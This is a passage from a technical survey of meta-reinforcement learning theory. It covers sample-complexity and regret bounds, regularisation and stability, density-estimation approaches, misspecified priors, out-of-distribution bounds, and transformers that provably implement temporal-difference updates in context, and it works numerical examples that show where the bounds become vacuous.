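Consider a tiny problem with 5 states, 2 actions, 2 possible costs and a horizon of 5 steps. Each step can extend a history in $5\times2\times2=20$ ways, which gives $20^5=3.2$ million histories. The logarithm of the number of policies is therefore about $3.2\text{ million}\times\ln2\approx2.22$ million. For the regret to be within a tenth of its maximum, $C_{\max}T$, the square root must be at most 0.1, so

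$$N\ge\frac{2\times2.22\times10^6}{0.01}\approx4.4\times10^8.$$

The confidence level has little effect, since setting $\delta=0.05$ adds only 3.7 to the 2.22 million. The bound is vacuous below about 4.4 million tasks, and each extra step in the horizon multiplies these figures by 20.

The count of histories is somewhat higher than necessary, because a deterministic policy's past actions follow from its observations and need not be counted separately. Leaving them out cuts the requirement to about 14 million tasks, which is still absurdly many for a problem with five states and five steps.

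The finite set of costs is essential. Tamar and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, in which each action's reward is fixed within a task and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across tasks. A sensible policy tries both actions once and then repeats the better one. But a policy can also use the exact pair of rewards to identify the task. For any finite training set, there is therefore a policy that picks the better action for every pair in the set and the worse action for every other pair. Once it has tried both actions, this policy averages 2/3 per step on the training tasks, the same as the sensible policy, but only 1/3 on new ones.

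### Why the exponential cannot always be removed

A better proof could lower these figures, but Tamar and colleagues show that no proof can remove the exponential dependence on the horizon in general. They construct $2^T$ equally likely tasks, each with its own binary code of $T$ digits. At step $t$ the agent moves to one of two states, which reveals digit $t$ of the code almost without error. Its actions have no effect until the end, when it chooses between two actions, one with a penalty of 0 and the other with a penalty of 1. An arbitrary rule determines which action is penalised for each code.

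The Bayes-optimal policy reads the code, applies the rule and pays almost nothing. A policy learned from training tasks can know the rule only for the codes in its training set. After $2^T$ random draws, the chance that a given code has never come up is

$$\Big(1-\frac1{2^T}\Big)^{2^T}\approx\frac1e\approx37\%.$$

The training data do not show which action has a low loss for these unseen codes, and for some rules the learned policy's average loss on them is at least 0.5, apart from a small correction for misread codes. With 20-digit codes and a million training tasks, its regret is then about 0.18, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. If the policy guesses on unseen codes, reducing the regret to 0.1 requires reducing the unseen share to 20%. For $T$-digit codes that takes about $1.6\times2^T$ training tasks, which is 1.7 million for 20 digits and 1.7 billion for 30.

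This proves exponential growth, but it does not show that the upper bound is close to the number of draws actually needed. With five digits there are only 32 tasks, and about 50 draws reduce the regret to 0.1. The upper bound for the same problem, which has 11 states, is about $2\times10^{10}$ draws.

The example also depends on two special features. First, the rule is arbitrary, so the codes in the training set provide no information about the others, much like the undetermined labels in the argument of Gastpar and colleagues. Second, the trial has only one episode. If the agent had several episodes in the same task, it could try one action in the first, see the result and choose correctly from then on, without any training. Tamar and colleagues point this out, and add that some ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms have regret that grows only with the square root of the number of steps,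 on any task. They leave open the problem of finding a form of regularisation that exploits this.

### Regularisation and stability

The main result of Tamar and colleagues does not require counting policies. To make training stable, they add a penalty to the cost at each history, equal to $\lambda$ times the Euclidean norm of the policy's action probabilities. With two actions, the norm is 1 for a deterministic choice and 0.71 for an even split, so the penalty favours randomness.

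Bousquet and Elisseeff had shown in 2002 that stability implies generalisation. Suppose losses lie between 0 and $B$, and leaving out any one training task changes the loss on every task by at most $\beta$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected loss}\le\text{training loss}+2\beta+(4N\beta+B)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

This is useful if $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$.

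The core of the stability proof is short. Let $\hat L$ be the regularised average loss, $\pi$ the policy that minimises it, and $\pi'$ the policy that minimises it when task $j$ is missing. The proof needs a quadratic growth condition, under which the loss rises at least as fast as the squared distance from the minimum:

$$\hat L(\pi')-\hat L(\pi)\ge\lambda\|\pi'-\pi\|^2.$$

On all the terms except task $j$'s, $\pi'$ does at least as well as $\pi$. Any disadvantage must therefore come from task $j$, which has a weight of only $1/N$:

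$$\hat L(\pi')-\hat L(\pi)\le\frac{\ell_j(\pi')-\ell_j(\pi)}{N}\le\frac{G}{N}\|\pi'-\pi\|,$$

where $G$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the policy. Combining the two inequalities gives $\|\pi'-\pi\|\le G/(\lambda N)$, so the loss on any task changes by at most $G^2/(\lambda N)$. This shrinks like $1/N$, which is fast enough.

In supervised learning, quadratic growth usually follows from convexity, but the expected cost of a policy is not convex. The paper's technical contribution is to derive quadratic growth instead from an analysis of mirror descent, an optimisation method.

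For actual tasks there is a complication. One inequality weights each history by how often it occurs across the training tasks, and the other by how often it occurs in task $j$ alone. To connect them, Tamar and colleagues assume that no history is more than $D$ times as likely in one task as in another under the same policy. The regret of the regularised policy is then at most

$$2\lambda T+\frac{2\kappa}{\lambda N}+\Big(\frac{4\kappa}{\lambda}+3C_{\max}T\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},\qquad\kappa=2D^2C_{\max}^2T^2|A|.$$

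The term $2\lambda T$ is the price of the penalty, which stops the policy from committing fully to the best action.

If a history is possible in one task and impossible in another, $D$ is infinite. This happens on the half circle, where a reward at a particular spot is certain for some goals and impossible for others. Adding noise to every transition makes $D$ finite, but it can still be large. In the five-state problem with 10% noise, the probability of a single step can still differ between tasks by a factor of about 90, so $D$ can reach $90^5$, or about 6 billion. The bound then requires more than $10^{48}$ tasks.

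The bound is more useful when the tasks are similar, for instance when they differ only in a few states that the agent can visit only rarely. $D$ then need not grow with episode length. The table compares how many tasks each bound requires for a regret of at most a tenth of the maximum. It uses the same 5 states, 2 actions and 2 costs, with $C_{\max}=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and the best value of $\lambda$, 0.025.

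| Horizon | Best policy on training tasks | Regularised, $D=1$ | Regularised, $D=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4.4\times10^8$ | $6.1\times10^9$ | $9.8\times10^{10}$ |
| 10 | $1.4\times10^{15}$ | $2.5\times10^{10}$ | $3.9\times10^{11}$ |
| 20 | $1.5\times10^{28}$ | $9.8\times10^{10}$ | $1.6\times10^{12}$ |

Regularisation removes the exponential term if $D$ stays fixed, so it requires far fewer tasks at longer horizons. But even at $D=1$, where all the tasks are identical and there is nothing to generalise across, the bound still requires billions of tasks.

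Tamar and colleagues have a separate result for a finite set of tasks, which replaces $D$ with the probability of the rarest task. For 100 equally likely tasks, a horizon of 5 and the same target, it requires about 6.5 billion draws, whereas seeing every task at least once takes about 520 draws on average.

### Estimating the task distribution first

Rimon and colleagues instead estimate the task distribution from the training tasks and then compute the Bayes-optimal policy for that estimate. For a finite set of tasks, the estimate is the frequency of each task in the training set. Their bound for the example with 100 tasks requires about 90,000 draws instead of 6.5 billion, and holds with higher confidence. The resulting policy is the unregularised $\hat\pi$, because minimising the average cost on the training tasks gives the Bayes-optimal policy for their observed frequencies. So for finite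 sets, much of the earlier requirement came from the proof, and the penalty was not needed.

Task frequencies are not useful when the tasks form a continuum, because no task is likely to appear twice. Rimon and colleagues therefore describe each task by a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers with a probability density $p(z)$. On the half circle, $z$ is the angle of the goal, so $d=1$. They estimate $p$ by kernel density estimation, which places a Gaussian bump of width $h$ on every training task and averages the bumps. The estimate $\hat p$ gives some probability to tasks between those in the training set, which acts as the regularisation.

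An error in the density has a limited effect on the policy. The total cost of a trial lies between 0 and $C_{\max}T$, so replacing $p$ with $\hat p$ changes any policy's expected cost by at most $C_{\max}T\int|p-\hat p|$. The computed policy is at least as good as any other under $\hat p$. Changing from $p$ to $\hat p$ and back again therefore gives

$$\text{regret}\le2C_{\max}T\int|p(z)-\hat p(z)|\,dz.$$

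The remaining question is how accurate $\hat p$ is. Suppose that the density is smooth enough for $|p(z)-p(z')|$ to be at most a constant times $\|z-z'\|^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The largest error of the estimate is then of order

$$h^\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{Nh^d}}.$$

Wide bumps blur the density, which increases the first term. Narrow ones leave few training tasks near any given point, which increases the second. The two terms are equal when $h^{2\alpha+d}=\ln N/N$, and substituting this value of $h$ gives the theorem. With probability at least $1-1/N$,

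$$\text{regret}\le2C_{\max}T\,|Z|\,c_d\Big(\frac{\ln N}{N}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}},$$

where $|Z|$ is the volume of the space of task vectors and $c_d$ is a constant that the paper calculates.

The horizon now enters only as a factor of $T$, but the dimension is in the exponent. To halve the bound, ignoring the logarithm, the number of tasks must grow from $N$ to $N'$ with

$$\Big(\frac{N}{N'}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}=\frac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{N'}{N}=2^{(2\alpha+d)/\alpha}.$$

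With $\alpha=1$ this factor is $2^{2+d}$, so halving the bound takes $2^3=8$ times as many tasks when $d=1$, as on the half circle, and $2^{12}=4{,}096$ times as many when $d=10$. The logarithm increases the number further. Starting from 100 tasks with $d=1$, halving the bound takes about 1,240 tasks rather than 800.

The result depends heavily on how one describes the tasks. If the five-state problem has no known structure, its description consists of every transition and cost probability. Rimon and colleagues count $|S|^2|A|+|S||A||C|$ of these, which is 70 here. Halving the bound would then take $2^{72}$ (about $5\times10^{21}$) times as many tasks. They conclude that the method of Tamar and colleagues is preferable for short horizons and similar tasks, and their own for long horizons and few dimensions.

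The rate also omits the constants, which are large. For the half circle, with the angle in radians, the bound is vacuous until $N$ passes 100 million, even with the most favourable value for the density's smoothness. Measuring the angle in other units lowers this threshold only to about 3 million. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the uniform half circle, because the density jumps to zero at the two ends, but it would cover a slightly smoothed version.

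Many task distributions are described by many parameters but vary in only a few independent ways. Rimon and colleagues first compress such task vectors to $d'$ dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the tasks vary most. The exponent in the bound then contains $d'$ instead of $d$. However, the bound gains a term proportional to $T^2$, and part of this term does not shrink with more tasks unless the tasks lie exactly in the smaller space. The method is also linear, so it could not reduce goals on a half circle, which is curved, from two coordinates to one.

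### Smoothing the tasks of a deep agent

Rimon and colleagues tested the idea on the task-inference method VariBAD. They used the encoder's hidden vector at the end of an episode as the task vector, because by then the agent has learned most of what it can about the task. During training, they fitted a kernel density to these vectors and sampled new ones from it. VariBAD's decoder then supplied the rewards for each sampled vector. The policy trained on these "dream environments" as well as the real training tasks.

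The original VariBAD study drew fresh tasks throughout training. Here the agent trained on a fixed set of 10, 20, 30 or 40 goals on the half circle and was tested on 50 others. Over 15 random seeds, the dream environments raised the average test return with 20 and 30 training goals. With 10 goals, VariBAD failed to generalise with or without them, and with 40 it was already nearly optimal without them. Rimon and colleagues describe the improvement as modest.

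The spacing of the goals may explain why 40 are enough. The longest stretch of the arc without a goal averages about 0.55 with 20 random goals and about 0.33 with 40. If the reward extends 0.2 from the goal, as in the version of Dorfman and colleagues, an agent at the nearest training goal would miss the reward for a new goal in the middle of the longer stretch but receive it for one in the middle of the shorter stretch. An agent trained on 40 goals could therefore do well just by passing through places where it has already been rewarded.

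They also tried making new tasks from random weighted averages of the hidden vectors. This worked less well than the kernel density, probably because averages of points on an arc fall inside the half circle, where goals never appear. The kind of smoothing therefore has to suit the task distribution.

This experiment supports the general idea of smoothing but doesn't test the theorem, which assumes known task vectors and an exactly Bayes-optimal policy. The agent had to learn its task vectors and used a network to approximate the optimal policy. It came close to optimal with 40 training tasks, although the theorem's bound is vacuous on this problem for any number below the millions.

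### What exact knowledge of the distribution is worth

More training tasks can at best reveal the task distribution exactly, and regret theorems show how much that would help. Regret here is the shortfall in reward relative to the best policy for the particular test task. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some sets of tasks, an algorithm that knows the distribution still has at least 1/16 of the regret of one that does not in the long run, because data from the test task eventually outweigh any prior knowledge. Over a fixed number $H$ of episodes the benefit can be substantial, since regret need only grow like $\sqrt{cH}$, where $c$ is the smallest number of tasks that together have probability at least $1-1/\sqrt H$. No method can do much better in the worst case. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*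 (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) assumes $M$ fully known tasks, any two of which differ noticeably in at least one state and action. An algorithm by Chen and co-authors eliminates candidate tasks in pairs and has regret of order $M^2\log(MH)$, ignoring the horizon. Mutti and Tamar prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to $M\log H$, so under this assumption alone a large set of tasks still leads to high regret even after perfect training. If each measurement can rule out a fixed share of the remaining tasks, the dependence on $M$ becomes logarithmic.

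### Acting on the wrong prior

All the sample-size results above assume that training and test tasks come from the same distribution. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) study how much an agent loses if its prior, the distribution it expects tasks to come from, is wrong. The prior may be wrong because there were too few training tasks or because the tasks changed.

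Their main setting is a bandit, a task with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The agent uses Thompson sampling, here with a new guess at the task before every step. They measure the error in the prior by the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the average rewards within a task differ by at most $B$, using the prior $P'$ instead of the true $P$ changes the expected total reward over $T$ steps by at most

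$$2T^2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')\,B.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of decisions. After any history, the two agents' choices differ by no more than their beliefs do, and the average difference between the beliefs is at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$. Over $T$ steps, the two agents' experience therefore differs with probability at most $2T\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$. The other factor appears because a single different choice can affect everything that follows, reducing the total reward by up to $BT$.

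The argument works for any agent whose choices change gradually with its belief, and Simchowitz and colleagues extend it to general sequential problems with hidden information. It cannot work for every Bayesian agent. One they mention always takes a certain action if its prior gives that action any chance of being best, so a tiny change in the prior can completely change what the agent does.

For Thompson sampling with many actions, there are pairs of priors for which the loss is about $T^2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')/2$, so the bound, including its quadratic growth in $T$, is tight up to a constant in the worst case. However, it is informative only if the priors are very close. The largest possible loss is $BT$, so the bound is vacuous once the distance between the priors exceeds $1/(2T)$, which is 5% for ten steps.

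A Bayes-optimal agent is less sensitive to errors in its prior than Thompson sampling is. Suppose its prior leaves out a tenth of the half circle but is otherwise uniform. The total variation distance is then 0.1, and a trial has 120 steps. A bound that is quadratic in the number of steps gives a loss of up to 2,880, although the maximum return is 120. The inequality of Rimon and colleagues, which is linear in the number of steps, gives 48. Their proof relies on the agent's policy being optimal for its own prior, which is not true of Thompson sampling. The actual loss is at most 12, because the agent can do worse only on the tenth of tasks that its prior leaves out.

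Estimating a prior accurately enough for the quadratic bound takes many tasks. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rates of the actions follow independent beta distributions, the sufficient number is of order

$$\frac{|A|^2\ln(|A|/\delta)}{\mathrm{TV}^2}.$$

With six actions and ten steps, keeping the loss within a tenth of the maximum requires a distance of 1/200. Reaching that distance takes about 7 million tasks, times a constant that depends on the true prior. If the actions' average rewards are Gaussian with unknown correlations, the factor $|A|^2$ becomes $|A|^4$.

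In the paper's simulation, with six correlated Gaussian actions and ten steps, an agent that spent 5,000 tasks learning the prior's averages and correlations earned almost as much reward as one that had the true prior. An agent that learned only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward. Both agents started with a wrong prior, but more tasks could not correct the second agent's because its form did not allow for correlations.

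### A bound with a term for changed tasks

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves a bound that is explicitly for out-of-distribution tests. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with discount factor $\gamma$ no return exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $P$ be the distribution of training tasks and $Q$ that of test tasks. The expected drop from the average training return to the test return is at most

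$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}+\sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;M_{1:N})}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}{N}}\right).$$

The first term measures the shift between the distributions. The other two contain mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the middle term, it measures how much the meta-parameters $\theta$ reveal about the particular training tasks, and in the last, how much each adapted policy, with parameters $\phi_i$, reveals about its own task $M_i$.

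The shift term alone exceeds the maximum return when

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}}{1-\gamma}>\frac1{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)>0.5.$$

Divergence is measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and half a nat is not a large shift. If training covers a fraction $s$ of the half circle and the test covers all of it, the divergence is $\ln(1/s)$. Training on 90% of the arc gives a divergence of 0.105 nats and a shift term of 46% of the maximum return. The bound becomes vacuous when training covers less than about 61% of the arc, which corresponds to a divergence of more than half a nat.

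Liu also splits the divergence into parts for the initial state, the dynamics and the rewards, and presents this as an advantage over the total variation distance of Simchowitz and colleagues, which combines all changes into one number. The split can show which part of the task has changed. However, Liu multiplies the largest single-step divergence in dynamics and rewards by the length of the episode. If an action succeeds 90% of the time in training and 80% in the test, the divergence is 0.037 nats per step, and the total passes half a nat after 14 steps.

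The divergence is infinite whenever training includes tasks that never appear in the test, because it is the average of $\ln(P/Q)$ over the training tasks and $Q$ is zero for those tasks while $P$ is not. The bound is therefore infinite for an agent that trains on the whole semicircle and is tested on half of it, even though broad training should help the agent. If the agent instead trains on half the semicircle and is tested on all of it, the divergence is only 0.69 nats. Liu's split version can also be infinite when tasks are deterministic, because any change in a guaranteed outcome makes one of its parts infinite.

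Total variation works better here. For a fixed agent, changing the task distribution changes the expected return by at most the total variation distance times the maximum return. In both of these cases, that limit is half the maximum return. Liu mentions total variation as a possible alternative for the supervised version of the bound, but leaves it for future work.

Even without any shift, the last term can make the bound vacuous when the agent has learned to adapt. Such an agent must end up with different policies for different tasks, so its adapted parameters carry information about which task it is in. If two tasks are equally likely and the right one can always be identified from the adapted policy, that information amounts to $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats. The information terms then push the bound above the maximum return, however many training tasks there are. Liu notes that the last term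 does not vanish with more tasks and calls it a residual bias.

Liu's separate subtask bound, for tests on a subset of the training tasks, avoids the infinite divergence. It uses a hypothetical setup in which tasks are drawn in pairs and a coin toss decides which member of each pair to train on. The bound depends on how much the agent's performance on the target tasks reveals about the coin tosses. One toss contains at most $\ln2$ nats, so each pair's contribution is finite. The bound divides the sum of these contributions by the number of training tasks that match the target. Liu concludes that adding many unrelated training tasks may not help and could even loosen the bound. However, pairs without a target task contribute nothing to the sum, so the extra tasks could loosen the bound only by altering the meta-parameters.

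The subtask bound also concerns a narrower quantity, which is how much performance on a target task depends on whether that task was selected for training. It requires training tasks identical to the target, which is reasonable for a short list of tasks. On the half circle, where goals vary continuously, the chance of an exact match is zero.

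## Theorems about particular learners: gradient adaptation and transformers

The bounds of Tamar and colleagues and of Rimon and colleagues assume a learner that finds the exact best policy for its training data. Actual agents are networks trained by gradient steps. A theorem about such a network can concern what it can represent, which weights training reaches, or how well the trained agent does on new tasks. These claims are separate because a transformer may be able to search the half circle perfectly with weights that training never finds, and training may converge to weights that work only for the training goals.

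### Gradient adaptation and stationary points

*On the Convergence Theory of Debiased Model-Agnostic Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Fallah, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first convergence guarantee for MAML-style reinforcement learning. The guarantee covers SG-MRL, a variant that corrects a bias in the original method. MAML's objective is defined using exact policy gradients in the inner loop, but an agent can only estimate these from a batch of episodes. Using the estimates instead biases the outer-loop gradient. For example, suppose an exact inner step would move a weight to 1, estimated steps move it to 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the gradient at weight $w$ is $w^2$. The correct gradient is 1, but the estimates average $(0+4)/2=2$, and taking smaller outer steps does not remove this error.

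SG-MRL instead optimises what the agent actually does. Let $J_M(\phi)$ be the expected return in task $M$ of a policy with weights $\phi$. The objective is the average return after an estimated step,

$$V_1(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[J_M(\phi_1)\big],\qquad \phi_1=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta\hat J(\mathcal D_0,\pi_\theta),$$

over tasks $M$ and batches of episodes $\mathcal D_0$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla V_1(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2_\theta\hat J\big)\nabla J_M(\phi_1)+J_M(\phi_1)\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal D_0}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(\tau)\Big].$$

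MAML uses only the left-hand term. The sum on the right appears because $\theta$ also determines which episodes the agent collects before it adapts. This sum raises the probability of episodes that preceded good performance.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards and a policy whose log-probabilities have bounded first and second derivatives, the second of which must change smoothly. Under these assumptions, SG-MRL finds weights with $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla V_1(\theta)\|\le\varepsilon$ using a number of gradient estimates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many. The constants are also large. With 100-step episodes, $\gamma=0.99$, inner batches of 20 episodes, and limits of 1 on the rewards and derivatives, the inner step size $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-6}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the largest permitted outer step, the theorem requires a batch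 of about 460 billion episodes per update.

An approximate stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, need not be a good policy. On the half circle, an agent that hardly moves from its starting point earns almost nothing, so both terms of the gradient are close to zero and the agent meets the theorem's criterion before training begins. Fallah and colleagues acknowledge that they establish only first-order optimality and suggest adding techniques for escaping saddle points, but these would not help here because the objective is flat in every direction.

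Like other convergence theorems, this one does not bound the generalisation gap when the algorithm has only $N$ training tasks. If the algorithm can draw fresh tasks from $p(M)$ at every iteration, $V_1$ is already the expected performance on new tasks.

In the simulated locomotion experiments, SG-MRL achieved a higher average return than MAML in eight of nine comparisons, over four random seeds. When a robot had to run in a given direction, for example, SG-MRL scored 580 after one inner step and MAML scored 466. These results are evidence that the additional term helps, but they don't test the theorem, because Fallah and colleagues measured returns rather than gradient norms and used a first-order implementation. That implementation leaves out second derivatives, so its steps are biased again.

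### Transformers that imitate an algorithm

An in-context learner can also learn its inner loop by imitation. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) analyses a transformer trained on $N$ recorded trials, each from a new task. One algorithm collects the trials, and an expert labels every step with the action it would take. Training maximises the probability the transformer assigns to the expert's actions, given the history so far.

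This framework covers two existing methods. In algorithm distillation, the expert is the same learning algorithm that collected the data. If that algorithm performs badly, so does its imitator, however many trials there are. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, in which the expert is given the task and labels each step with the optimal action. The transformer is not given the task, so the best it can do is match the probability that each action is optimal given the history. Sampling from those probabilities is Thompson sampling, so even a perfect imitator would search the half circle inefficiently.

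For rewards between $-1$ and 1, the expected total reward of the transformer differs from that of the algorithm it imitates by at most

$$cT^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{N}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a trial and $c$ is a constant. The covering number $\mathcal N$ is the number of representative networks needed to approximate every network in the class, so it plays the role of the list length in the finite-class bound. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ measures how far the best network in the class is from the target algorithm, and more data cannot reduce it.

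The factor $\mathcal R$ is the price of learning from another algorithm's experience:

$$\mathcal R=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{probability that the expert takes }a_t}{\text{probability that the collector takes }a_t}\right].$$

The value of $\mathcal R$ is 1 in algorithm distillation. But if there are two actions, the collector chooses at random, and the imitated algorithm is deterministic, each step contributes a factor of 2. Then $\mathcal R=2^T$, which is about a million after 20 steps. Lin and colleagues suggest including trials collected by the imitated algorithm itself. If these make up half the data, $\mathcal R$ is at most 2.

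Lin and colleagues also prove that transformers can represent three standard algorithms. The first is LinUCB, which is for bandits whose rewards are linear in known features and picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. The construction refines a regression estimate from layer to layer, and the number of layers it needs grows roughly with $\sqrt T$. The other two algorithms are Thompson sampling for linear bandits and UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for small MDPs.

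Together, the two results bound the regret on new tasks from the same distribution, provided that training finds the network with the highest likelihood. The proof does not show that gradient descent finds it. For the paper's bandit problem, with 5 features, 10 actions and 200 steps, $\ln\mathcal N$ is of order $10^{12}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Limiting the loss from finite data to 0.1 per step would take about $10^{19}$ trials, again far more than are used in practice.

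In the experiment, 100,000 trials were enough for an eight-layer transformer to do about as well as LinUCB. A second transformer, trained on optimal actions, closely matched Thompson sampling on bandits with five actions. However, Lin and colleagues noticed in early experiments that their transformers generalised poorly to shifted rewards and longer trials. The guarantee for a trained network covers only the pretraining distribution, although the constructions work for every input. Lee and colleagues report that their transformer generalised to some tasks outside its pretraining distribution, so how well a transformer generalises probably depends on the kind of shift.

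### A layer that performs a temporal-difference update

Imitation trains a transformer to behave like a known algorithm, so it is not surprising that the transformer implements one internally. It is less obvious why agents such as RL², which are trained only on reward, should learn an algorithm at all. Theoretical work on this question began with policy evaluation, which means estimating the value $v(s)$ of each state $s$, defined as the expected discounted return from that state under a fixed policy.

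Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this by comparing successive estimates. If $x_i$ is the feature vector of a state and $x_i'$ that of the next one, a linear estimate of the value is $w\cdot x_i$. With a step size of 1, an update over a batch of transitions is

$$w\leftarrow w+\sum_i\big(r_i+\gamma\,w\cdot x_i'-w\cdot x_i\big)\,x_i .$$

The bracket is the TD error, the amount by which the reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceeds the current estimate.

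Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) show in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a layer of linear attention can perform this update exactly. An attention layer adds to each column of its input a weighted sum of information from other columns, with weights that depend on how well the columns match. Standard attention passes the matching scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to 1. Linear attention uses the scores as they are.

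Suppose a policy alternates between two states, A and B. Leaving A earns 0, leaving B earns 1, and $\gamma=0.5$. The true values satisfy $v(A)=0.5\,v(B)$ and $v(B)=1+0.5\,v(A)$, so $v(A)=2/3$ and $v(B)=4/3$. Let the features be $(1,0)$ for A and $(0,1)$ for B. With one transition from each state and a query about A, the input is

$$Z=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\0&0.5&0\\0.5&0&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

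The left column describes the transition from A to B and the middle column the one from B to A. Each contains the features of the starting state, the features of the next state times $\gamma$, and the reward. The right column contains the query's features and zeros. The layer computes

$$Z\leftarrow Z+PZC\,(Z^\top QZ),\qquad P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}-I&I&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix},$$

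where the blocks of $P$ and $Q$ correspond to the two feature vectors and the reward, and the fixed mask $C$ stops the query from influencing the other columns. $P$ allows only the bottom row to change. If $e_i$ is the bottom entry for transition $i$ and $e_q$ that for the query, multiplying out gives

$$e_j\leftarrow e_j+\sum_i e_i\,x_i\cdot(\gamma x_j'-x_j),\qquad e_q\leftarrow e_q-\sum_i e_i\,x_i\cdot x_q ,$$

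and the network's estimate is $-e_q$.

At the start, the entries for the two transitions are 0 and 1, which are the rewards and also the TD errors when $w=0$. The first layer changes the entry for A to $0+1\times0.5=0.5$ and the entry for B to $1-1=0$. These match the TD errors after one TD update, which changes $w$ from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$. Each layer thus adds the current TD errors to the estimate and replaces them with the next ones.

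| Layers completed | TD errors in the bottom row (A, B) | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0.0625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

The estimates approach 2/3 and 4/3 as the number of layers grows. The weights contain no information about A or B, so the same network can evaluate any policy that the prompt describes in this format. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends the result to standard softmax attention with another construction, which uses a version of TD that weights past states by their similarity.

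### Whether training finds these weights

Wang and colleagues trained linear transformers on many randomly generated evaluation problems, with an objective that rewarded only good value estimates. The weights repeatedly converged to the TD construction, although the architecture can represent other evaluation algorithms. Their theorem partly explains this. For a single layer, the TD weights belong to an invariant set, which means that once the weights are in the set, training keeps them there on average. The set also contains other weights, and the theorem does not show that training reaches it.

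Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to deep networks whose layers share one set of weights. They prove that at the TD weights, the expected training update shrinks to zero as the number of layers $L$ goes to infinity. In the proof, the expected TD error is at most proportional to $\gamma^L$, while the gradient that multiplies it grows no faster than about $L^2/2$. The product of these two factors tends to zero, but with $\gamma=0.9$ it is still about 20 at 30 layers, the depth used in the experiments, and only falls below 1 at about 76 layers.

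The paper describes the TD weights as a global minimiser of a pretraining loss, because the loss is the size of the expected update, which is zero at those weights and cannot be negative. This is weaker than it sounds, since the expected update is zero at every stationary point. The result therefore resembles that of Fallah and colleagues, except that the value estimates at this point are known to be good. The theorem also assumes a prompt that lists every state with its exact transition probabilities. In the experiments, networks trained on 20,000 random versions of a small chain problem reached the TD weights, and their error on new chains fell as the context grew. They reached the same weights when the training target was the observed return instead of a TD estimate, so they were not simply copying the rule that trained them.

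However, correct answers alone do not show which algorithm a network is running. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that TD with a smaller step size converges to the same values. In the two-state example, a network that took half-size steps would also approach 2/3 and 4/3. When they trained only on the output after 30 layers, that output was within 0.04 of TD on new tasks, but the intermediate estimates were off by up to 0.63.

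Their remedy is an auxiliary objective that checks the increment and the update rule separately. Gradient descent on this objective provably reaches the TD weights from any starting point if the training tasks are varied enough. This is the only global convergence result among these papers. The proof relies on making the problem quadratic, with some of the attention weights and the whole encoder that prepares the context fixed in advance. When Zhao and colleagues trained encoders that compress the context, the error levelled off at 0.50 or more however much context they allowed, while their hand-constructed encoders reached 0.10 or less.

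### Learning to improve a policy

An agent also has to choose actions, which evaluation alone does not do. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that one layer of linear attention can also perform an update of SARSA, which applies TD to the values of state-action pairs. The layer outputs the updated value weights, which the agent uses to act and collect new data for the next prompt. A similar construction works for actor-critic methods, which update a policy and a value function together.

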